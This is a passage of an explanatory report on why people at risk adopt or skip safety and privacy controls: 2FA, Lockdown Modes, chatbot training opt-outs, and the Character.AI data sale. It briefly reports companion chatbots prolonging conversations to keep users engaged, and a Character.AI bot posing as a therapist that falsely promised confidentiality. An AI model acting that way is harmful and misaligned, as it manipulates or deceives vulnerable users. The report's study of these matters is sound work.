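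Which explanation is right makes little difference to predicting uptake, since a person who thinks the safer model is worse will not opt in to it, and neither will a person who feels she is losing a friend. It matters much more for deciding what to do next, because a better substitute might satisfy the first person, while the second could reject any substitute.

### Heavy users and break reminders

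Some people who use chatbots heavily are aware of the risk. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who used ChatGPT or the companion app Replika, found that many ChatGPT users worried about dependency, especially when their use had quickly spread beyond its original purpose. About a third of users of both products reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. Users also described benefits to their mental health and their confidence with other people. Someone who has experienced both harm and benefit may well know the risk and decide to continue.

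Children who use AI a lot report something similar. Common Sense Media found that 42% of daily users would find it hard to go without AI for a month, compared with 20% of all the children who used it. They may not see this as a problem, though. In the UK survey, 41% of children thought AI could be a great source of emotional support. While 45% worried about people their age getting really close to AI, as if it were a friend, they may not have been worried about themselves.

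People with the most reason to stop using a companion app may also be the least likely to stop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, at two points in time. More intensive use at the start predicted continued use later, with the odds of continuing nearly doubling for each unit on the intensity scale (odds ratio 1.95). Sustained companionship also predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study did not assign anyone to use the app, so something else in people's lives may explain part of the pattern.

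Companion chatbots may not be habit-forming for everyone. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants were randomly assigned to use a companion chatbot or play word games as a daily task. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group had kept using it for at least a few days, while 40 of the 65 in the other group had kept playing word games. But these participants used the chatbot because researchers asked them to. People who seek out a companion because they are lonely could respond very differently.

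In August 2025, OpenAI added a mild safeguard to ChatGPT, a reminder that suggests a break during long sessions. Users don't have to find or turn on a setting, so not knowing about one is no longer a barrier. But they can dismiss the reminder and carry on, so it may reach everyone it is meant for and have no effect. Measuring how many people stop when they see a reminder, and how soon they return, would help show whether it works. OpenAI has not published these figures, and there is little research on how distressed users in particular respond.

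Reminders to take a break may also have to compete with the product itself. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions described constant follow-up questions. One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better. The conversation might have ended there, but the companion asked him to tell it more. Another user's companion wished him a good day when he left for school and said it wanted to hear all about it that night. A pop-up that suggests a break is a weak prompt compared with these messages.

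### Do these barriers predict uptake?

The test of level mostly can't be applied here, because Pew, Common Sense Media and the UK Safer Internet Centre measured knowledge, worry, rules and conversation rather than use of the controls. How often a family talks about AI doesn't show whether they have linked their accounts. The surveys make it plausible that many parents never get as far as looking for a control, but they don't include the uptake figure needed to confirm it.

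A person who does not know about an opt-in setting will almost by definition not use it, unless someone else turns it on. Not knowing about the danger is a less certain predictor. In the Common Sense Media survey, 59% of children who used AI had had a safety talk, compared with 36% of those who did not use it. Parents may talk to their children about safety because they see them using AI, which would support the idea that awareness leads to action. Or parents who are interested in AI may both encourage its use and talk about it. To settle this, researchers would have to ask the same parents what they know and check whether their accounts are linked. They would need to do the same for other risks, because people who know about a danger may not know about its remedy. For instance, 71% of the children knew that chatbots might train on what they typed, but they did not necessarily know where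 to turn this off.

Unwillingness should be the strongest predictor of the three, since an unwilling person has already considered the setting and rejected it. The GPT-4o dispute can't be used to test this, because the routing applied regardless of which model a user chose, leaving no groups that accepted or declined it to compare.

Evidence from interventions is also limited. The Leiden review found that security training helps on average, but this does not show that a campaign raised the use of a particular setting. No published experiment has shown a campaign or a prompt raising the use of AI safety controls. Still, 51% of the children in the UK survey wanted more school lessons on using AI safely.

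A developer could run the missing experiment cheaply by showing a notice about linked accounts to a random half of the parents who use its chatbot, then counting how many in each half link an account within a month and still have the link six months later. If parents mainly fail to link accounts because they don't know they can, clearly more of those who saw the notice should do so. A similar trial could withhold break reminders from a random group of heavy users, excluding anyone who seemed to be in danger. The developer should report the results for the heaviest users separately, because an average over everyone could hide a group that dismisses every reminder.

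## Cost, complexity and lost functions

A reporter who expects an attack may still leave a restricted mode off because it limits the live web access she needs for her job. Protection can take money, time or effort, or remove a useful function. These burdens are heavier for some people because designers neglected their needs, for instance by assuming that everyone has a reliable phone.

Cost and set-up time stop people from starting to use a protection. Lost functions and extra logins last as long as it is on, so they can also lead people to turn it off later.

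### What protection costs people at risk

A lack of money underlies several cases that Warford and colleagues class as competing priorities, including the New Yorkers' use of insecure food apps. Another is the use of public Wi-Fi by people without homes to apply for government benefits, which they would hardly have needed with a mobile data plan. Some New Yorkers also could not afford their own phone plans, so they stayed on family plans that could let relatives they did not trust monitor them.

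2FA can put people who are short of money at risk of losing their accounts. *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users* (Matthews, Bursztein and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than nine years of work at Google, including a study of people in transitional homeless shelters. These people could lose a phone to theft or their phone service to an unpaid bill, and they could then lose any accounts that needed that phone to log in. Backup codes help only if a person saved them and still has them.

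For most people, 2FA takes little time. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, by Golla, Ho and colleagues (2021), cites an estimate from university logs that the average user spends tens of minutes a year on it. *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability* analysed tens of millions of records from two US universities and found that more than one in twenty attempts failed or ended early. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of one widely used system, found that 4.35% of logins failed because the person did not complete the second step.

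A lockout can do far more harm than a failed attempt. Golla and colleagues also cite a survey of 4,275 people at Brigham Young University, a year after the university made 2FA compulsory, in which half reported at least one lockout. A student can usually ask the IT desk for help, but someone in a shelter who loses access to her email may miss an offer of housing. The average number of minutes is therefore a poor measure of the harm 2FA could do her.

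Political campaign workers often faced phishing, yet only a minority of those interviewed used the strongest form of 2FA. Campaigns mainly lack time. They are short-lived, have tight budgets and often have little or no IT support. They also spread sensitive data over many work and personal accounts, so someone has to set up 2FA many times. Practice on one website may not help much on the next. *A Systematic Study of the Consistency of Two-Factor Authentication User Journeys* (2022) compared 85 websites and found little consistency, except that 2FA was usually optional and had a similar name, description and place in the account settings.

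Cost is a weaker explanation for why few abuse survivors used 2FA. According to Matthews and colleagues, 2FA may not keep an abuser out while he physically controls the survivor, but it may be one of the first things to recommend once she lives apart from him. A survivor who leaves it off while living with her abuser may have judged correctly that it would not help. Combining both situations in one uptake figure would hide this.

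### What Apple's Lockdown Mode removes

Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in September 2022 to protect a small number of people from highly targeted spyware, such as Pegasus. Some of this spyware can infect a phone without its owner tapping anything. The mode closes many of the routes it could use:

- **Messages:** It blocks most attachments except certain images, video and audio, and removes link previews.
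- **Web pages:** It blocks some complex web technologies, so pages may load slowly or not work properly.
- **Calls and invitations:** It blocks FaceTime calls from people the user has not called before, and invitations to Apple services from people she has not invited.
- **Photos:** It removes shared albums from the phone and strips location data from photos she shares.
- **Connections:** It turns off 2G, stops the phone from joining insecure Wi-Fi automatically, and requires her to unlock the phone before connecting it to a computer or accessory.
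- **Work phones:** It prevents an employer from enrolling the phone in its management system while the mode is on.

As of March 2026, Apple said it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode. This is encouraging, but spyware can go unnoticed, and we can't tell how many successful attacks to expect without knowing how many targets use the mode. Researchers have found that Lockdown Mode can block and reveal one Pegasus attack. The FBI could not get into an iPhone in Lockdown Mode that it seized from the US reporter Hannah Natanson, though the mode may not have been the reason.

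Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues (2024) conducted the first academic study of Lockdown Mode and revised the study in 2026. They used autoethnography, in which a researcher systematically records and analyses their own experience. Benedikt Mader kept a journal while using an Android phone for a month, an ordinary iPhone for a month, and then the iPhone in Lockdown Mode for three months in 2023. The last phase produced 203 journal entries and 84 screenshots, and the team discussed Mader's observations every week.

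On most days the mode made little difference. Mader wrote early on that it "could as well not be active". But its occasional effects could be serious. On a hike, Mader had to rely on a friend to navigate because a website did not show the map of the route. Mader could have exempted the website, but chose not to after reading Apple's warning about sophisticated attacks.

Other functions had no such exemption. The mode blocked PDF and Word files in iMessage and hid their names, so the user could not tell what she was missing. She had to turn off the whole mode to open one. A journalist who often receives documents might turn it off repeatedly, including to open a document that contains an attack. She could use another messaging app, since the mode mainly restricts Apple's own apps, but Apple did not suggest this.

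Mader and colleagues also criticised Apple for not explaining who the attackers might be, what they could do, or how each restriction would help. The researchers took some time to work out that the mode mainly blocks technical attacks from outside. The mode did not stop the phone from automatically sending the user's name and photo to contacts, which could expose someone who had given them an alias.

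Vague information can also make Lockdown Mode seem more disruptive than it is. When Mader could not buy a transit ticket, the mode seemed a possible cause, but the fault was in the ticket app. A less persistent user might have blamed the mode and turned it off.

The mode also sent many notifications. After joining a family group, Mader was repeatedly notified that the phone would not share screen-time data with the group, and could not turn these messages off. Other notifications appeared when callers' phones tried to share contact details. Most of the warnings concerned harmless events. Someone who learns to ignore them might miss a warning about a real threat, although the mode had no function for detecting attacks.

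These findings come from one security-conscious computer scientist who was not known to be a target. The researchers chose this method partly because studying at-risk users could have endangered them. The method can identify problems with the mode, but it can't measure how many people those problems deter. The scientist may also have remembered annoying incidents more easily than uneventful days. The study did not cover features that Apple added in 2025. Reviewers from the YouTube channel Techlore used the mode for two months and reported little friction.

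A person who fears for her life might accept a missing map more readily than Mader did. She might also suffer more from blocked calls if her work depends on hearing from strangers. Mader and colleagues suspected that few people used the mode, but they had no data on how many did.

### Four user states and the principles behind them

To judge Lockdown Mode, Mader and colleagues used a framework from Matthews and colleagues, which describes what people need and feel before, during and after an attack. It has four states:

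- **Prevention:** The person tries to reduce future risk, for example by turning on 2FA. She is usually fairly calm.
- **Monitoring:** She watches for signs of an attack, for example by checking which devices have used her account.
- **Active event:** She knows or suspects that an attack is happening and usually wants to stop it. She may be too panicked to think clearly.
- **Recovery:** The attack has ended, or she has decided that she can't or shouldn't stop it. She tries to repair the damage and may still be traumatised.

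People can go through these states in any order, skip some, or be in two at once. Most of the content creators Google's researchers studied took up protections only after a serious attack. This is a problem for any setting that takes effort to turn on, because people may want it most when they are too distressed to complete a long set-up.

Matthews and colleagues list 20 design principles for the four states. Mader and colleagues applied the 12 for prevention and monitoring:

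| State | Principle | Verdict on Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Teach people about digital safety | Not met: Apple explains the threat too vaguely |
| Prevention | Make safety options easy to find | Not met: the mode is at the bottom of a settings menu |
| Prevention | Make strong protection the default | Mixed: off by default, but one choice turns on everything |
| Prevention | Offer several options, especially ways to delete | Not met: one mode for everyone |
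| Prevention | Provide private spaces on shared devices | Not met, but outside the mode's purpose |
| Prevention | Keep security updates small | Not met |
| Prevention | Support older devices | Met |
| Prevention | Let people trade functions for safety | Mostly not met: few exceptions |
| Monitoring | Show how far shared information reaches | Not met |
| Monitoring | Make data sharing transparent | Not met |
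| Monitoring | Put controls where people need them | Not met: system settings only |
| Monitoring | Warn about possible dangers | Not met: too many harmless warnings |

The principles don't all matter equally for spyware, and Matthews and colleagues offer them as starting points rather than best practice, so this result is less damning than it looks. The principles can also conflict. More exceptions would restore useful functions, but Matthews and colleagues note that every added option makes a product more complex for everyone. An exception for PDF files could also reopen a route the mode is meant to close.

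### Restricted modes, stricter logins and memory in ChatGPT

Adults can turn on several protections in ChatGPT for themselves, each with its own costs:

| Control | Steps | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | Open Settings, select Security, turn on the mode, confirm | Live web browsing, deep research, agent mode, file downloads by ChatGPT, some images and many live connections to other services |
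| Advanced Account Security | Enrol in Settings, add two secure ways to sign in, save recovery keys, sign in again on every device | Password login, recovery by email or text message, and longer login sessions |
| Memory off | Turn off memory in Settings | Answers that use details from earlier chats |

Turning on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode takes less effort than turning on Apple's, which also requires a passcode and a restart. The larger drawback is the loss of functions afterwards, which depends on what a person uses ChatGPT for. Someone who only drafts letters loses very little, but someone who relies on agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself, can no longer use it.

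OpenAI explains its mode's limits more precisely than Apple does. The mode is designed to block only the last step of data theft by prompt injection, so a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong. It leaves memory, file uploads and image generation unchanged, and does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

However, OpenAI has been less clear about the size of the threat. In an earlier FAQ, it described prompt injection as "not currently a major risk", The Decoder reported. On its current help page, it calls prompt injection a known security risk but does not estimate how often it succeeds. A reporter deciding whether to give up live search would need some idea of that rate.

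Users can also turn off ChatGPT's mode for a single chat, an exception that Apple's mode lacks. A reporter could keep it on while working with notes from a source and turn it off to search for public records. This makes the mode less inconvenient, but she has to judge correctly which tasks need protection. If she pastes the notes into an unprotected chat, her account will still count as having the mode on.

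According to OpenAI, administrators of managed workspaces can choose which apps, and which actions within those apps, remain available. Users of personal accounts can't, so a freelance journalist may have to give up functions that a newspaper's administrator could keep for staff.

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a longer set-up. A user needs at least two passkeys or physical security keys, and at least one has to work across devices. A passkey is a login credential that replaces a password and is stored on a device or in a password manager. Users who start on a phone have to finish enrolling in a web browser. A bundle of two physical keys costs $68, less than half the retail price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key*. People with suitable devices can avoid this cost by using passkeys instead.

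Research that Golla and colleagues review found that security keys took considerably longer to set up than text-message codes, and that older adults had trouble handling such small objects.

The most serious drawback of Advanced Account Security is the risk of permanently losing the account. Recovery keys restore access after a 48-hour wait, but OpenAI's support staff can't restore it for someone who has lost those keys and every way to sign in. The limits on recovery also protect the user, since an attacker who has taken over her email can't use it to get into ChatGPT. A journalist with a safe at home may find that protection worth the risk, but a person in a shelter who keeps her phone and recovery keys in one bag could lose every way into her account in one theft.

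Turning off ChatGPT's memory requires little effort, but a person then has to repeat her circumstances whenever they matter. This could be tiring for someone who uses ChatGPT to manage an illness or a long legal case. Turning off memory could also protect an abuse survivor if her partner opened her account and asked ChatGPT for information about her. However, it does not necessarily delete saved memories, and old chats may contain the same details.

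Neither Apple nor OpenAI has published uptake figures for these controls. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, reports how many people could turn on the mode but not how many did.

### Does lowering the cost raise uptake?

The best evidence comes from 2FA, where Golla and colleagues tested prompts on US Facebook users who did not have it. In their first experiment, 697,212 people saw one of nine prompts, each pairing one of three headlines with one of three explanations. Telling people that they could turn on 2FA "in just a few minutes" had no effect on how many clicked to do so. Explaining that Facebook would ask for a code for logins from unfamiliar devices raised the odds of a click by 28%. A headline about what users could do to protect themselves raised the odds by 33%.

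In absolute terms, these gains were small. The odds of a click after the most neutral prompt were about 0.01, so roughly one person in 100 clicked. The better explanation would raise this to about 1.3 in 100, and adding the better headline would raise it to about 1.7. Three further experiments changed the design of the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Increase in the share who clicked |
|---|---|
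| Adding the user's first name | 26.3% |
| Covering the whole news feed | 22.1% |
| Adding a grey "Not Now" button | 11.1% |

Set-up time may still matter to people, even though the "few minutes" message failed. The message described the set-up time without reducing it, and Golla and colleagues suspected that "a few minutes" still sounded too long. The more successful explanation also told people that they would not need a code at every login. People may therefore care more about ongoing effort than set-up time, although the explanation may also have worked by making 2FA easier to understand or trust.

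Among people in the experiments who turned on 2FA, 95.2% still had it on 90 days later. But Facebook's 2FA removed no functions and rarely required a code, so people may be less likely to keep restricted modes on.

An experiment on breached passwords supports combining motivation with practical help. In *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) gave 1,386 people a warning about the consequences, instructions for changing the password, both or neither. The warning made people more likely to say they would change their password. People who received both were more likely to actually change it, but the effect was small.

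Rewards could also offset some of the burden. *Get a Free Item Pack with Every Activation!* (2019) describes an older survey in which 9% to 19% of users, depending on the type of 2FA, had adopted it because of an incentive, and 37% to 44% because they had to.

None of these studies made a restricted mode less restrictive, which would be the most direct test. OpenAI could randomly give some personal users the app-by-app choices that workspace administrators have, then compare how many people in each group turn on Lockdown Mode and keep it on. It would also need to check how many exceptions users make, since more people could use the mode but get less protection from it.

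The order test is whether more burdensome controls have lower uptake. This comparison needs care because other factors may also affect uptake. A 2015 study estimated that at most 6.4% of Google users had 2FA, while Dropbox reported in 2016 that fewer than 1% of its users did. The protection was similar, so the difference may have had more to do with how much people valued each account or how aware they were of the option than with the burden of using 2FA.

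People who try ChatGPT's Advanced Account Security are probably more likely to give up during set-up, because it requires keys and a plan for recovery. With Lockdown Mode, more people will probably give up afterwards, as they run into missing functions or turn it off for one chat after another. OpenAI could check this in its records, leaving out members of its cybersecurity programme who have to use Advanced Account Security.

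## Distrust of the provider and the use of privacy settings

The switch that stops OpenAI from training on a person's chats is free, takes seconds to use and leaves ChatGPT's functions in place. Price, effort and lost functions therefore can't explain much of why people don't use it. Some don't know about the switch or don't mind the training. Others may doubt that the company would stop training on their chats if they used it.

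A person can distrust a tool, the company behind it, or a government with power over that company. Someone who distrusts the tool thinks it doesn't work, perhaps because its encryption is weak. Someone who distrusts the company thinks it may break its word. Someone who fears the government may think the company is honest but still expect it to obey a court. A technical test could settle doubts about the tool, and an audit might settle doubts about the company. Neither would help a person who fears a subpoena (a legal demand for records), because she is safe only if the company no longer has the records.

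### Distrust does not always keep people away

Ilori (2025), in *Use of digital security tools by human rights defenders in African contexts*, surveyed 41 human rights defenders in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Senegal and Zimbabwe. About 65% believed the state was watching them. Many still relied on WhatsApp and Facebook, which they could use despite expensive data, old phones and unreliable connections.

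People may also trust a tool because others around them already use it. The Hong Kong protesters in *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021) organised mainly on Telegram, which was already popular before the protests and allowed groups of tens of thousands. They also thought it was more secure than other apps. They mostly avoided Signal, an encrypted messenger, because it exposed their phone numbers and did not let them delete other members' messages. WhatsApp also required phone numbers, but they knew it well and felt safe using it in small groups of friends. They trusted Telegram partly because it had features they needed and partly because they misunderstood it. One protester wrongly believed that its group chats had end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages.

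People who fear a government can also come to distrust companies it might pressure. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried that the authorities could subpoena the companies and use the chats to prosecute them. Women in states with less restrictive laws felt safer and trusted the AI companies more. During the Sudanese revolution, one activist avoided linking a Saudi phone number to Twitter because they believed the Saudi government could access users' data through its stake in the company.

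Some people avoid a technology altogether. One activist in *My Whereabouts, my Location, it's Directly Linked to my Physical Security* (2025) was wary of what an iPhone could do and avoided smart devices. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) reports the views of 60 LGBTQ+ people on using chatbots for advice about health and relationships. Thirty-six felt positive about it and twelve felt negative. Some of the twelve rejected AI in general, and the researchers doubted that better safeguards would change their minds.

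Partial avoidance may be more common. Only 12% of the LGBTQ+ respondents had asked or would ask a chatbot about sexual topics, compared with an average of 39% for other questions about relationships. These people would look like ordinary users in a developer's records, because the records would not include the questions they had decided not to type.

The wider security research offers less evidence of this barrier than it might seem. Distancing was common in the studies that Warford and colleagues reviewed, but the people who cut back most sharply were usually escaping an attacker with extensive access or power. Survivors of human trafficking, for example, abandoned devices to hide their new location, which they would have had reason to do even if they trusted the manufacturer.

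### The company holds the conversation

Users of an encrypted messenger need only limited trust in its provider, because the provider can't read their messages. A chatbot developer normally has to process a message in readable form to answer it. The company that offers the privacy setting therefore also holds the conversation, and users can't see what happens to it on the company's servers.

Distrust could then push people in opposite directions. A person who thinks the company wants her data has a reason to turn training off. But if she also thinks the company would ignore her choice, the switch is pointless. An invented example with 1,000 users shows how the two effects can hide each other:

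| Belief | Users | Share who opt out | Number who opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the company | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Wary of the company, but believes the switch works | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Believes the company would ignore the switch | 200 | 5% | 10 |

Suppose a service has 400 users who trust the provider, 400 who are wary of it and 200 who think the privacy switch does nothing. If 5%, 40% and 5% of these groups turn the switch on, uptake is 19%. A scandal then makes 200 trusting users wary and convinces 200 wary users that the switch does nothing. Uptake is still 19% (10 + 160 + 20 = 190 of 1,000), although the number of trusting users has halved. If half of the 400 users who now think the switch does nothing close their accounts, uptake rises to 22.5% (180 of 800), even though no one has changed the setting.

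Researchers could separate these effects by matching survey answers to account records. If distrust mainly motivates people to opt out, the most distrustful users should opt out most often, and opt-outs should jump after bad news about the company. If distrust mainly makes people feel that the switch is pointless, the most distrustful users should opt out least, and they should write less or stop using the service. If both happen, opt-outs could rise with mild distrust and fall with severe distrust, and a linear correlation might be near zero. A survey therefore needs separate questions about whether the company wants to use people's chats and whether it would honour the setting.

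### What each setting stops

The main privacy settings protect against different people. An abuse survivor may be hiding a chat from a partner who will open her account that evening, while a migrant may worry that a government will request their data a year later.

| Setting | Someone who opens the account later | Training by the company | A court that demands records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | No protection | Stops training on new chats | Little or no protection |
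| Temporary chat | Keeps the chat out of the history | Stops it for that chat in ChatGPT | Protects only once the company has erased its copy |
| Deletion | Removes the chat from the history | Can't undo training that has already happened | Protects only once the company has erased its copy |
| Activity history turned off in Google's Gemini | Keeps new chats out of the history | Stops it for new chats, unless the user sends them as feedback | Protects only once Google has erased its copy |

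Providers may keep a temporary chat after the user closes it. In 2025, OpenAI's usual practice was to erase temporary and deleted chats within 30 days, and Google kept Gemini chats for up to 72 hours even with activity history off. A temporary chat is also not anonymous if the user is logged in.

AI developers can keep copies of some chats even when a user has chosen otherwise. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that Google kept chats for three years if its human reviewers had read them, though it separated them from the user's account. All six developers they studied appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly to investigate safety problems or check quality. Google and OpenAI both warned users not to type personal information that they would not want a reviewer to see. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for someone asking for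 help with an abusive marriage.

### Defaults at six developers

King and colleagues at Stanford University examined 28 documents from six US developers, covering the policies in force in May 2025 and a change that Anthropic announced that August. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Before that change, Anthropic had trained only on the chats of people who explicitly agreed.

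| Developer | Clear way to opt out of training | Teenagers' chats | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Unclear | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Yes | No users under 18 allowed | 30 days after an opt-out, otherwise five years |
| Google | Disputed | Trains on them only if the teenager agrees | 18 months, which the user can change to three or 36 |
| Meta | Not specified | Probably trains on them | As long as Meta considers necessary |
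| Microsoft | Yes | Does not train on them | Not indefinitely |
| OpenAI | Yes | Probably trains on them | Indefinitely |

The entry for Google is "disputed" because King and colleagues contradict themselves. They report in the text that they found no clear way to opt out, but they list one in their summary table. A likely reason is that Google tied the choice to Gemini's activity history, so anyone who opted out of training also had to give up their saved chats. OpenAI's users can opt out without losing theirs.

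Opting out of training at Anthropic also cut the time the company kept chats from five years to 30 days. Someone who fears a subpoena would benefit greatly from this, but she might miss it if she thought the setting only affected training.

Training is still on by default at OpenAI and Anthropic. For the other four companies, the comparison covers policies as of 2025, and developers revise these policies often. The rules are also hard to find. King and colleagues needed six documents to establish OpenAI's practices, and most of the companies put important details in separate notices or FAQs. A user who reads only the main privacy policy could believe that no opt-out exists.

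### What chatbot users know and do

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. The researchers first examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine privacy and security controls. They showed each participant four of the nine, so about 157 people answered questions about each control. Some had already used the controls for emotional conversations:

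| Control | Had used it before |
|---|---|
| Deleting a conversation | 46% |
| Using a chatbot without logging in | 35% |
| Deleting the account and its data | 25% |
| Training opt-out | 14% |
| Processing on the user's own device | 4% |

These figures only approximate uptake. A person may have deleted one chat and kept a hundred, and some of the participants' chatbots may not have offered every control. The survey also left out people who avoid chatbots, who may be the most distrustful.

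Participants rated how each control would affect their willingness to use a chatbot and how protected they would feel. The training opt-out did worst on protection, with the odds of a higher rating about a quarter of those for deleting a conversation (odds ratio 0.25). This comparison with deletion doesn't prove that people would feel safer without an opt-out, but their written answers show that the switch itself alerted many of them to the use of their data for training. Others did not understand the switch, and one person wondered whether the data would train "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot".

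Many participants distrusted even the controls they understood. In their written answers, 121 participants (34%) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 59 (17%) thought that no control offered meaningful protection. "I can delete my Facebook account, but I can't make them delete their copy," one wrote. The study did not report whether participants who doubted the controls used them less, so it does not show whether distrust predicts uptake.

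Privacy controls can also lead people to reveal more. About a third of the participants (116) said the controls, especially deletion, would help them be more honest with a chatbot. Forty of them also doubted that the controls worked. If a control fails, a person who revealed more because of it could be worse off than one who never trusted it.

The same control can seem protective or dangerous depending on whom a person fears. Participants who worried about a partner or relatives liked 2FA because it could keep out someone who knew their phone's password. But one person would not use a chatbot with 2FA because it could legally link the conversations to them. The same objection applies to identity checks. A related fear is that a frank conversation could lead to a police visit.

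Much smaller studies suggest that many people never find the settings they might distrust. The ten participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) completed tasks with a chatbot whose controls for training and memory were in the same place as ChatGPT's. None looked for the controls. When the researchers added a panel showing the controls next to the chat, eight people explored them and five used at least one. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a few students already used ChatGPT's controls before the study: three mentioned temporary chats, two deleting their history and two the training opt-out.

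Awareness explains the panel's effect better than distrust does, because people who thought the controls were useless would have had little reason to try them. But the ten participants were doing set tasks and had little at stake. A dissident might examine the same panel and decide not to trust the company behind it.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, a US federal court gave ChatGPT users a reason to doubt that deleting a chat would erase it. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, including deleted and temporary chats. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions but not Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected and lost. Its duty to preserve new chats ended in late September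 2025.

OpenAI opposed the order publicly and did not secretly break its promise, so users could have been right to think the company was honest and still had their deleted chats preserved. For several months, the order removed the main protection that deletion offers against a later legal demand, though it did not make the chats public or give the newspaper free access to them. Users could not have avoided this by choosing a different privacy setting. Those whose chats were not covered by the order were mostly using versions that an employer or university had bought.

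The episode could also show whether distrust makes people use protective settings more or less. OpenAI could compare how often people used temporary chat and deletion before and after news of the order spread. A fall would suggest that people now saw these settings as pointless, while a rise in training opt-outs over the same weeks would suggest that the news had made others more protective. OpenAI would also have to count the people who left, since they would be missing from both figures.

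### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A privacy promise may also have to outlast the company that made it. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. According to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company's data cover about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors, and include chat logs, IP addresses, location information and risk scores.

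The lead bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company's opening offer was $10 million and put no privacy limits on the buyer. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users' renewed consent.

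Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million and says a court hearing was still due in December. Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of the technology, which Character.AI says does not give Disney access to user data.

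Forty-two attorneys general oppose the sale. They say Character.AI promised users that it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman but did not require one. The court has since ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman can advise the court but can't block the sale.

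Character.AI users chose to confide in one company, and their chats may soon be held by another that they know almost nothing about. Character.AI's chief executive says the new owner is committed to keeping the community safe. The buyer is taking over a working service, so it may handle the chats much as the old owner did. Opting out of training does not prevent a change of owner, and deleting chats before the sale would help only if the company had also erased its own copies.

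Some users may have trusted the chatbot itself. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The chatbot could not keep that promise, but a teenager who believed it would have seen no reason to look for a privacy setting.

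Independent checks might reassure people who doubt that a company deletes their chats. A participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said that confirmation from an outside agency or watchdog would give them much more confidence in temporary chats. A developer that had passed an independent audit could tell a random half of its users, then compare how many in each half used temporary chat over the next three months. If distrust had kept people from using it, the difference should be largest among those who had said beforehand that they doubted the company's promises. People who mainly feared a court order would have less reason to change their behaviour, because a judge could still stop the company from deleting chats after it passed the audit.

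## Fear of what a protective setting may trigger

A protective setting can work as promised and still put its user in danger, because someone else may notice it or learn something from it that the user was hiding. For example, an independent audit could show that a company deletes chats when users ask, but that would not help a woman whose partner notices that her chats are gone.

An at-risk person may fear retaliation by someone who objects to the protection, or exposure of a secret such as their immigration status or sexuality. Safety alerts can raise both fears because they are designed to tell another person about a conversation.

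### Protection that other people notice

*Safer Digital-Safety Research Involving At-Risk Users* (Bellini, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) reviews 196 academic papers for ways in which research can endanger the people it studies. One danger is that abuse will escalate. If a study leads a survivor to lock her abuser out of an account, he could respond by stalking her or watching her more closely. The warning is for researchers, but it applies equally to a product that urges her to change her password.

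AI privacy and security settings differ in how easily a partner would notice them. If a woman enrols in ChatGPT's Advanced Account Security, she has to sign in again on every device, so a partner who reads her chats on the family tablet would immediately lose access. Deleting a long chat history could also make him suspicious. He probably would not notice that she had turned off training on her chats unless he opened her settings, but that setting does not hide her chats from him.

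A survivor who waits to change her password until she has moved out may be making the safest choice, and repeated reminders to act now could put her at risk.

Activists and aid workers may have to worry about phone searches. Warford and colleagues describe how the International Committee of the Red Cross had to hand over devices to meet armed groups. A security app might keep messages unreadable in such a search but also make the phone's owner look suspicious. An activist who expects to pass a checkpoint could therefore have good reason to carry a phone with only ordinary apps.

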